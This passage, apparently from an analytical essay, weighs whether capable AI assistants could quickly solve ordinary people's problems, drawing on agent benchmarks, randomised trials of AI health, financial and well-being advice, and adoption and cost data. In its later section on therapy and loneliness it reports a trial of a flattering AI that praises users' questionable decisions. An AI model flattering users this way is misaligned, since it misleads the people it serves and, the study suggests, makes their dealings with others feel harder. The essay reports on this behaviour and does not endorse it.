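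Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent's score on a task runs from 0 to 1 depending on which it satisfies. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the same test, gives the formulas, which in words are:

partial score = average of the scores on all tasks

full-completion score = share of tasks with a score of exactly 1

An agent that scores 0.8 on every task has a partial score of 80% and a full-completion score of 0%. An agent that completes three tasks in ten and makes no progress on the rest scores 30% on both. If Ruth's errand were one of the tasks and had twenty equally weighted steps, an agent that did every step except filing the claim would score 0.95, but Ruth would receive no money.

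The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6% of tasks but had a partial score of 54.8%, which means it got 43% of the way through the unfinished tasks on average. The value of this partial work depends on the task. Half of a research summary may save someone an hour, but a half-submitted visa application may be worse than none.

Agents can rank differently on the two scores. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Comparing one agent's partial score with another's full-completion score is not useful.

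Even two full-completion scores may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* reports results on 82 of the 108 tasks, from a later release of the test. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used all 108 tasks but let its agent type commands directly into the system as well as use the screen, which most official comparison agents did not do. EverydayBench passes a task that earns 85% of the marks, provided no part of the work scores below 3 out of 5, whereas *OSWorld 2.0* requires every mark. So the difference between 20.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* in June and 55% on EverydayBench in November does not measure progress.

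The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* mostly knew how to click, type and write code. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. Several of these failures were failures of diagnosis or of choosing among aims, even though the tests are nominally about using a computer.

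Tasks that people find easy were often hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy. For example, one booking site had a moving pop-up advertisement. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the close button used to be.

All these tests leave out the problems at the bottom of the table. Zhang and colleagues removed tasks that needed an identity check or a code sent to a phone, and some that needed a real payment. None of the tests measures whether a couple stayed together. An agent with a perfect score on all of them would be very good at errands, but we would still know little about how well it helped with loneliness.

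### What people bring to an assistant

If most of what people want help with resembles the tax form, the weaker version of premise 3 would cover many of their problems. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and elsewhere, is the largest study of the question. They used software to sort a large sample of conversations by topic. Nearly 80% of use fell under practical guidance, looking for information, or writing. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection.

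That 1.9% share would still be around 340 million messages a week, since ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion a week by July 2025. The share also doesn't measure how much each problem matters to people, since someone may ask for twenty recipes in a month and mention their marriage once. People also tend to ask for what they think they can get, so if few ask a chatbot to end their loneliness, that may only be because few expect it to.

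Requests to agents look different, because agents can act. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MyPCBench*, went through 2,749 anonymised requests and uses from OpenClaw's online community and turned some of them into 184 test tasks for a simulated user with a full set of accounts:

| Type of task | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One limited action | 35% | Pay a friend back $100 |
| Several linked actions | 26% | Invite people to a watch party and put it in the calendar |
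| Comparing sources | 14% | Check whether the user can afford two trips already booked |
| Adding up and reporting | 12% | Rank the people to whom the user sends money each month |
| Looking up a personal fact | 7% | Find the user's airline loyalty status |
| Finding a habit | 6% | Work out what the user usually tips |

The first two rows make up 61% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 55% of all tasks, but only 36% of those that involved seven or more apps.

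The table probably exaggerates how much of life consists of such errands. OpenClaw's users are enthusiasts willing to set up their own agent. Jang and colleagues also dropped requests that a simulated computer couldn't handle, such as a request to call the user's mother. That call might have been about an errand, or the user might not have spoken to her in a year.

### Two ideas of what the assistant is for

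People who want to build such an assistant disagree about what it should do when someone asks for something they may regret. In a July 2025 letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, imagined everyone having their own superintelligence that knew them well and helped them reach their goals, be better friends and become who they aspire to be. He contrasted this with directing superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work.

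Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) starts from the observation that people often make decisions that they later wish they hadn't. It describes five tools:

- recommendation feeds that people are still glad to have read weeks later
- a tutor that builds lessons around what someone doesn't know
- a researcher that prepares a briefing before a decision
- a coach that asks questions and mostly listens
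- a "guardian angel" that warns people when they are about to do something they could seriously regret

The two ideas overlap, since Zuckerberg also wants people to grow and Forethought also wants them to get what they want. They would differ if Ruth told the assistant at one in the morning to send her landlord a furious email. An assistant meant to carry out her goals as she states them would send it. Forethought's version would suggest waiting until morning or offer a calmer draft, and leave the choice to her.

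Forethought's approach better suits the problems in the later rows of the table. Its coach would help people separate "what I want" from "what I think I should want", and Forethought proposes starting with questions such as whether to break up with a partner. The coach would leave the decision to the user. Forethought warns that handing over decisions entirely could, if taken too far, gradually leave humanity with little power.

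An assistant that judges what Ruth will endorse later also has difficulties that a simple errand-runner avoids. It can judge wrongly, and an assistant designed slightly differently could manipulate her while claiming to know her better self. Its makers would struggle to collect training data because people often can't say what they would endorse. Warnings that are often mistaken would just annoy her. Forethought expects that some of the people who would gain most from a coach will be among the least likely to use one, because they are not open to questioning themselves.

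## What trials show when people take advice from AI

Even if the assistant gives Ruth good advice about her headaches, she may still have them next month. The weaker version of premise 3 is that the assistant could solve many personal problems and make progress on most of the others. That depends on whether people end up better off, which tests of agents on websites can't show.

Randomised trials can test whether advice from an AI helps people. Researchers randomly assign some people to use the AI and others to get something else, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the AI. The comparison matters a great deal, because an AI can look good compared with a waiting list but bad compared with a search engine.

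Several trials have found little or no benefit. A weak result could have four explanations:

- The model was wrong.
- The user described the problem badly.
- The user did not act on the advice.
- The problem did not yield to advice.

Ruth gets better only if none of these happens, so the chances multiply. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she describes her headaches well enough, a 90% chance that the AI then gives the right advice, a 75% chance that she follows it, and a 50% chance that headaches like hers respond to advice. Her chance of getting better because of the AI is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 20%. An AI that was never wrong would raise that only to 22.5%, while one that always got the full story from her would raise it to 34%. If she told it everything, it was always right and she always followed its advice, the chance would still be only 50%.

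### Three models that did better alone

The clearest evidence about bad descriptions comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the patient should do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

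When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which implies that the control group succeeded in nearly half of cases.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average. So about 26 of the 60 points between the models' score and the users' score were lost before the model named a relevant condition, and about 34 were lost afterwards.

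The loss before that point came partly from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that lacked necessary information, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The loss afterwards came from how users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

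The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The models alone chose the right action for the patient only 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Perfect communication would have closed that gap of more than 12 points, but the advice would still have been wrong in nearly 44% of cases. The models' own errors therefore explain more of the failure to choose the right action than poor communication does, although poor communication explains most of the failure to name the condition.

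The participants were role-playing, so they lacked a real patient's fear and knowledge of the pain. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests, but think it is unclear whether the people using them would do better too.

### An AI that asks the questions

Doctors ask questions to find out important things that patients haven't mentioned. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could do the same. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms of their own to five versions of a chatbot, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four had instructions to keep drawing out information before giving a final list of likely diagnoses.

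The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate, counting a list as accurate if its top five included the right diagnosis. Since the underlying model was the same, the improvement came from how it ran the conversation. In 517 cases the researchers also compared the AI's lists with clinicians' lists, and the AI's were more accurate. But the clinicians had only the transcripts, so they couldn't ask questions or examine anyone. Also, the diagnoses counted as correct were the ones participants said a clinician had given them.

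This is good evidence that AI can get better descriptions from people, even without a newer model. However, Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list rather than what people concluded from it, which is what Bean and colleagues scored. A better interview might not reduce the larger loss in Bean's trial, which came after the AI had named the condition.

An assistant can also end an interview too early. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) describes a test of whether GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and three Qwen models could tell if they had enough medical information to answer a question. Without extra reasoning, they misjudged 34% to 43% of the basic cases. All five made fewer errors with reasoning. But if a case still lacked something essential, adding one more relevant fact made every model more likely to decide wrongly that it had enough information. After three sensible questions about Ruth's lunches,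 the assistant might stop before asking whether she had hit her head.

Google has also tried an interviewing AI on people who were about to see a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study, offered to 5,960 American adults, that compared two structured agents with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about as safe. The agents' users more often said they felt prepared and knew what to ask. But they answered right after the conversation, before anyone could know whether it had improved the visit.

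### When the model is wrong

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. That month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its triage, or how it judges the urgency of care, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. According to MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*, the chatbot recommended too little urgency in more than half of the emergencies among the 60 scenarios tested.

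No patients took part, so a user's poor description can't explain this result. Advisory Board (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that people normally give ChatGPT Health more context by answering follow-up questions. A replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), also attributes part of the failure to the format of the test's questions. The objection is fair, but real conversation doesn't necessarily make an AI look better, and in Bean's trial it made all three models look much worse.

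*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compares 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and finds no overall improvement with newer models. The best, o1-mini, chose correctly between emergency care, ordinary care and self-care 78% of the time. All 16 models are now several generations old, so this is weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

### Most people followed the advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, found that most people followed the advice AI gave them, so ignored advice is unlikely to be the main reason for weak results. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about their hobbies.

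Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received some advice from the chatbot. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done so.

The trial found no lasting difference in well-being between people who got advice from AI and people who chatted about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up it scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

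People who followed the advice felt better than people who didn't. But this was just as true of the hobby group, so the advice may have contributed little to the difference. Someone ready to make a change may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons.

AI advice may still be useful. Both groups talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether doing so is better than nothing. One 20-minute conversation is also a small intervention, and a broad measure of well-being may miss a specific improvement. If Ruth started eating lunch and her headaches stopped, she would be glad, but she might still report being lonely and worried about money.

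The researchers found potential harm in only 0.09% of the AI's messages. But safe advice can still be useless. "Try to get more sleep" is easy to agree with but often doesn't help. Giving the AI participants' personal details may have helped slightly. Those participants scored 0.05 higher at follow-up than participants whose AI didn't have such details, but still no higher than the hobby group.

How much people like an adviser is a poor substitute for measuring whether its advice helped. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about the participants. The study didn't measure whether anyone's relationship improved.

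### Pensions and small businesses

Financial outcomes are easier to measure than well-being, but the results are no more encouraging. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants divided a fixed pension balance among several investments and saw recommendations from general-purpose language models. They changed their choices substantially in response, but the changes mostly altered how much risk they took, without a robust improvement in returns for a given level of risk. This is roughly what one would expect if nobody can reliably pick investments that beat the market.

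According to *AI Financial Advice* (2026), the financial advice people get from AI varies partly because of what they ask, how much they reveal and how they frame the problem. Two people with the same debts could therefore get different plans from the same model.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment on small businesses, in which some owners in Kenya received an AI adviser that used GPT-4, an older model. On average, they did no better than owners who didn't receive it. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained from the advice, while those who were struggling did worse.

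So an average of zero can hide real gains and losses. The struggling owners may have had harder problems or been less able to tell which suggestions suited their business. A better model could help in both cases by giving fewer bad suggestions. But if success depends mainly on the owner's judgement or spare cash, a better model might help the strong owners even more.

### Therapy and loneliness

Some of the most positive results come from chatbots that researchers built for therapy. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues tested one called Therabot by randomly assigning 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either the chatbot or a waiting list (Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that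 Therabot reduced symptoms of all three more than waiting did. Users trusted it about as much as a human professional, according to *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025).

The comparison group was on a waiting list and knew they weren't being treated yet. The trial is good evidence that Therabot works better than no treatment, but it doesn't show whether Therabot works better than ChatGPT, a self-help book or a therapist.

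Results without a comparison group are even harder to interpret. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used an AI from the company Slingshot. Within ten weeks their depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations, a large drop. But people often seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. The researchers also classed 57.2% of participants as not responding, so the large average improvement was compatible with little change for most users.

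The design of a chatbot may affect whether people keep to a programme. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 45 students a chatbot designed to teach mindfulness skills, a general chatbot or a web page of text. Students kept to the programme in 71.4% of weeks with the tailored chatbot, 53.3% with the web page and 42.3% with the general chatbot. The general chatbot did worse than the web page, but with so few students the differences could be due to chance.

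Giving up AI may reduce loneliness slightly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, half for two weeks and half for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and its members met more people in person. The longer break had no significant effect on mood, broader well-being or hours worked.

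Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the effect probably didn't come from giving up an AI friend. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI. If Ruth had asked a colleague about her deposit, it might have started a friendship, although a letter from the assistant would get her money back sooner.

The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. Two weeks after the trial, the gap in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, but by then only 66% of the one-day group were still answering, compared with 76% of the two-week group. If the people who dropped out differed between the groups, that could account for some of the gap.

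*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, an AI well-being app, at several universities. Students with the app became slightly less lonely than students without it (a standardised effect of 0.03). So the kind of AI and the way people use it probably matter more than whether they use it at all.

Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) reports that the assigned differences had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Lonely people may have used it more, which makes surveys of heavy users a poor guide to its effects.

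Flattery may do more damage. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to an AI that flattered them, one that challenged them, a neutral one or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship. An assistant that praised Ruth's furious email at one in the morning would be pleasant to use, but it might make dealing with people who disagree with her feel like more work.

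### What better models and agents would change

None of these trials gave people an agent that could send the letter, book the scan or pay the bill. But we can still ask which of the four failures such an agent, or a better adviser, could prevent.

| Failure | A better adviser | An agent that acts |
|---|---|---|
| The model was wrong | Prevents much of it | May carry out the mistake |
| The user described the problem badly | Can ask better questions | Can also check bills, records and messages |
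| The user did not act | Can make the advice easier to follow | Can do the paperwork, but not the exercises |
| The problem did not yield to advice | Helps only if it finds a new solution | Helps only if action through a computer was what was missing |

Bad descriptions seem the easiest failure to fix. New instructions alone improved Gemini 2.0 Flash, and an assistant with access to Ruth's calendar might notice the missed lunches before she mentioned them. Wrong answers should also become rarer as models improve, although the test of ChatGPT Health is a reason not to assume that they already handle emergencies safely.

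An agent would make the most difference to problems where people know what to do but don't do it. Many people never contest a wrong bill. But failure to act explains little of the UK trial's results, since three quarters of participants said they followed the advice. An agent might still have helped some of those who didn't, for instance by booking gym sessions or drafting job applications.

The trials with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 are too old to show how often a current model would be wrong or how well it would question a patient. Newer models might also get different results for well-being and business, if better advice solves problems that mediocre advice didn't. But a new model won't by itself make a struggling business profitable or relieve someone's back pain, so the newest models need their own trials.

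A trial could settle the matter by giving half of a large group a capable agent for a year and the other half ordinary search and chatbots. At the end, researchers would compare how much money people in each half had recovered, how many of their symptoms had gone away and how many friends they still saw.

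## How quickly people would take up a capable assistant

In those trials, researchers recruited people and gave them a chatbot. Outside a trial, people have to hear about the assistant, want it, and trust it enough to tell it their problems. Premise 2 of the overnight argument is that nearly everyone does all of this at once.

### Copying a program to everyone

The case for premise 2 is that a company with a working assistant could send it to a billion phones in a day, and most people who would use it already own a phone that can run it.

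AI Impacts points out that people who already have a program tend to switch only gradually to a slightly better one. Someone whose agent already wins three deposit disputes in four might not bother to switch to one that wins four in five.

AI Impacts concedes that human-level AI might spread fast if it appeared today, because it would be so much more capable than current computer systems. But its arrival today would itself be a jump in ability, so this case for rapid uptake depends on premise 1.

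The reply is weaker for products that update automatically. People who use ChatGPT don't have to install each new model, because OpenAI can change the model behind the app. A small gain in ability can also make an assistant much more likely to finish a long errand, which gives people a good reason to try it.

People who already use an assistant could have a much better one the day it is released. The remaining questions are how quickly everyone else would start using one and what existing users would let it do.

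### An S-shaped curve

New products tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. Uptake is slow at first, when few people know anyone who has the product. It is fastest in the middle, and slow again at the end, when the people left are hard to reach or don't want it. The simplest curve of this kind is the logistic curve:

share who use it = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

Here t is the date in years, m is the date at which half of people use the product, e is about 2.718, and r is the growth rate. On this curve, the number of users per non-user grows by the same factor every year. At 10% there is one user for every nine non-users, and at 90% there are nine users for every non-user, so the ratio has to grow 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, which gives:

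years from 10% to 90% = 4.4 ÷ r

Adoption of the product takes 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90% at a growth rate of 1 a year, and 44 years at a rate of 0.1 a year.

The table applies this formula to five technologies in the United States. The figures for the first four are approximate. The ChatGPT figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which includes a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026.

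| Technology | Share at two dates | Growth rate per year | Years from 10% to 90% at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, homes | 35% in 1920, 90% in 1970 | 0.06 | 78 |
| Electricity, homes | 35% in 1920, 68% in 1930 | 0.14 | 32 |
| Smartphone, adults | 35% in 2011, 90% in 2023 | 0.23 | 19 |
| Internet, adults | 14% in 1995, 52% in 2000 | 0.38 | 12 |
| ChatGPT, adults | 23% in 2024, 44% in 2026 | 0.48 | 9 |

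The rows cover different parts of each curve, so the ranking is rough. Still, ChatGPT has spread faster than the other four, though not much faster than the internet did in the late 1990s. Electricity spread slowly partly because workers had to run a wire to every house. People could use ChatGPT with the phones and internet connections they already had, so its lead over electricity isn't evidence that people have become more willing to try new things.

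The internet also shows that extending an early trend can mislead. At its early rate, it would have reached 90% of American adults by about 2006, but it took until about 2019. The share of families with a telephone even fell for a while during the Depression. At its recent rate, ChatGPT will reach 90% of American adults in about 2031, but it will take much longer if its growth tapers off as the internet's did.

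Worldwide growth looks more dramatic. OpenAI's published figures, collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), show that ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch in November 2022, 100 million weekly users a year later, 400 million by February 2025 and 800 million by October 2025. It passed a billion in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion in late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

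That is a twelvefold rise in under three years, or a doubling about every nine and a half months. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion, though far fewer people were online when Facebook began. Even so, a free product that millions of people heard about in its first week took nearly four years to reach 1.2 billion people, only about one person in seven.

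### Trying it, using it and trusting it

"Adopting AI" can mean anything from once asking ChatGPT for a poem to letting an agent run your bank account, so it helps to distinguish between having tried an assistant, using it every week, spending hours on it, and handing over accounts and decisions. The overnight argument depends on people doing the last of these, because the assistant can't file Ruth's claim or pay the court fee unless she lets it.

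More people and businesses try AI than use it often. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* describes a survey of small and medium-sized American businesses in which 88% had used AI at some point, 74% used it at least occasionally and 44% used it often. Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots, but only 24% used them every day. The share using chatbots was up from 33% in 2024, although Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* reports that Pew changed the wording of the question in between.

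Good figures on hours of use are harder to find, but the number of messages allows a rough estimate. In July 2025, about 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. If a message and its answer take a minute, the average user spent less than half an hour a week on it. Some people surely spent whole days on it, so the typical user probably spent less than the average.

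People also use chatbots for some kinds of problem much more than others. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used them to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% were using them in October 2026 to learn about that year's elections. People can have an assistant for years without thinking to use it for a problem such as loneliness.

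Giving an assistant access to accounts is a bigger step still. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI's Dots agents can sign in to websites with a user's passwords and pay for purchases, but the user has to permit sign-ins and confirm every payment. The National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* mentions surveys in which people were reluctant to let agents read their email, rebook travel, move money or shop on their own.

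Many people would accept an assistant's help but want a human to make the decision. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Most were open to AI taking on administrative and medical tasks if a human reviewed its work. But 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable. A patient who wants a doctor to approve the assistant's diagnosis still has to wait for the doctor.

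### How firms have taken it up

Firms may adopt AI faster than individuals because they have lawyers, budgets and competitors. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said they had, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The share has kept rising, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the same survey. On a logistic curve, that is a growth rate of about 0.5 a year, almost the same as ChatGPT's among American adults. At that rate, the share of firms using AI would take about nine years to go from 10% to 90%.

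Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of those with 250 or more employees said yes. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that after the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", the figure for those firms was around 30% by February and 41% by October. Much of the rise from 12% to 30% probably came from the new wording.

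In October 2026, the Census Bureau changed the question again, this time because of an executive order. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI". Kent Applied's table has 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two surveys with the new wording, so the change seems to have made little difference so far.

These figures count every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper on the winter of 2025–26, puts the share of firms using AI at 18%, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Workers also use AI that their employer hasn't formally adopted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several surveys and finds that about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work in November 2025.

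FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure for firms, with more than half paying for an AI product by September 2026. The difference between paying for AI and using it can't explain the gap, because a firm that pays for AI has usually used it recently. The two sources probably cover different kinds of firm.

In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme, and 86% of them used AI. But only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 63% of the users turned to AI every day,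 but only 18% used agents. The figure for agents is especially low given that people who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most.

A sudden rush would probably show up first in firms' plans. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. In the spring, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later, and the actual share in autumn was about 25%. Firms slightly underestimated how many of them would use AI, but their plans gave no sign that most were about to start. However, they were planning around the AI they knew, not an assistant that always worked.

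### Enough computing power for a billion people

Copying the assistant to a phone costs almost nothing, but running it costs more because the company's computers have to do the computation for every user.

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that a billion people each use 100,000 tokens a day, roughly the number of tokens in a novel, and that a million tokens cost $2. Then:

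1,000,000,000 people × 100,000 tokens = 100 trillion tokens a day

100 trillion tokens × $2 per million = $200 million a day, or $73 billion a year

That is 20 cents per person per day, or $73 a year. Many people would pay that to get $1,200 back, but the assistant in the thought experiment is free, so somebody else would have to pay. Mediasat puts OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion a quarter, so the bill would be nearly twice the company's revenue.

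An agent may need far more than 100,000 tokens a day because it reads web pages, looks at screenshots, checks its work and retries when something fails. If each person used 2 million tokens a day, the cost would rise to $4 a day each, or $1.46 trillion a year for a billion people. Prices may fall, and if they halved every year, the original $73 billion a year would drop to about $9 billion after three years. But people would probably give their agents more to do as prices fell.

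Demand would be hardest to meet on the first morning. 100 trillion tokens a day averages about 1.2 billion a second. If everyone tried the assistant at breakfast, and half of the day's tokens fell within one hour, the computers would have to produce about 14 billion a second. The company could not buy chips that had not been made yet at any price, so it would have to make people wait, limit their use, or give them a weaker model. Differences in time zone would spread the load somewhat.

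OpenAI already rations access to Dots. Until December 2026, it offered Dots only on its Pro plan and some business plans. It then added the $20-a-month Plus plan. Over 100 million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users are paying customers, so about eleven in twelve pay nothing, and the company has not said whether the nonpaying users will get Dots.

### When a company holds the assistant back

A company might also build the assistant and decide not to release it, or release it only to some people. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic, for example, which the public could not use however well they worked.

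The company would have good reasons to hold a strong model back. An agent that can navigate any website, fill in any form and keep trying until it succeeds would be useful to Ruth, but also to someone who wants to empty her bank account. The company may want months of testing before it trusts its safeguards. It could instead release a version that refuses some requests, but some users would then not get help with their problems.

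Location can also delay uptake. OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September, but people in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland could not use them until December. Even then, only subscribers in the United States could use the service that lets Dots pay for things. Someone in Paris with Ruth's problem would have waited nine weeks for an agent that still couldn't pay the court fee.

Reluctant users take up an assistant one at a time, as in the S-shaped curve, but a company can lift a restriction for a whole country in an afternoon. By then, people may have been reading about the assistant for months and be eager to try it. A restriction can therefore delay uptake and also make it more sudden when it comes.

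### If the assistant always worked

All the surveys so far are about AI that makes mistakes, so they may be a poor guide to how quickly people would take up an assistant that never does. One way to find out is to ask which of people's reasons for not using AI would disappear. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) reports that 51% of American adults never use one and lists their reasons. People could give more than one. The last column is a rough judgement.

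| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | If the assistant always worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% | Would fade for people with a problem it could fix |
| Worried about personal information | 54% | 24% | Would stay |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45% | 30% | Would go, once people believed it |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | Would mostly go |
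| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | Might fade as use became normal |

Inaccuracy is the reason for not using an assistant that a capable one would most clearly remove, but people would first have to find out that it worked. Suppose Ruth wants to see enough successes in a row that an assistant that fails once in a hundred errands would have less than a 5% chance of producing them. She needs to see 299, which takes about ten months at one errand a day, even if the assistant is perfect from the start.

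People deciding whether to trust the assistant can also rely on other users' experience. If a million people used it on the first day and none of them reported a failure, the news would persuade many others within days. The absence of complaints is good evidence for problems with quick results, such as a wrong bill, but poor evidence for tax returns, because the tax office might not query a return for two years.

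Lack of interest might also be easier to change than it looks. Pew found that 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to start using a chatbot within a year, and only 5% thought it very likely. But they were thinking of the chatbots they knew about. Someone with no interest in talking to a computer may still be very interested in an assistant that could end their back pain, especially after seeing a neighbour recover from theirs.

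Privacy is different, because a better assistant would probably need to know more about its user. To fix a problem at once, it might have to read Ruth's messages, bank statements and medical records. Even if it always works for her, she can't tell from that who else can see them. According to The Next Web, 71% of Americans expect AI to make personal data less secure. Users also have to trust whoever runs the assistant. In a November survey, only 33% of American adults had confidence in tech leaders, the lowest figure for any group in Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026).

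Privacy worries could keep many people from using an assistant. If 51% of adults don't use chatbots and 54% of those non-users give privacy as a major reason, the people giving that reason make up about 28% of all adults. If all of them refused to use an assistant, even a perfect one would reach at most 72% of adults.

Many people seem to use products they say they dislike if the products are useful enough, so negative opinions of AI probably understate how quickly people would take up a capable assistant. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) finds that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves, but also the most likely to use it. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over.

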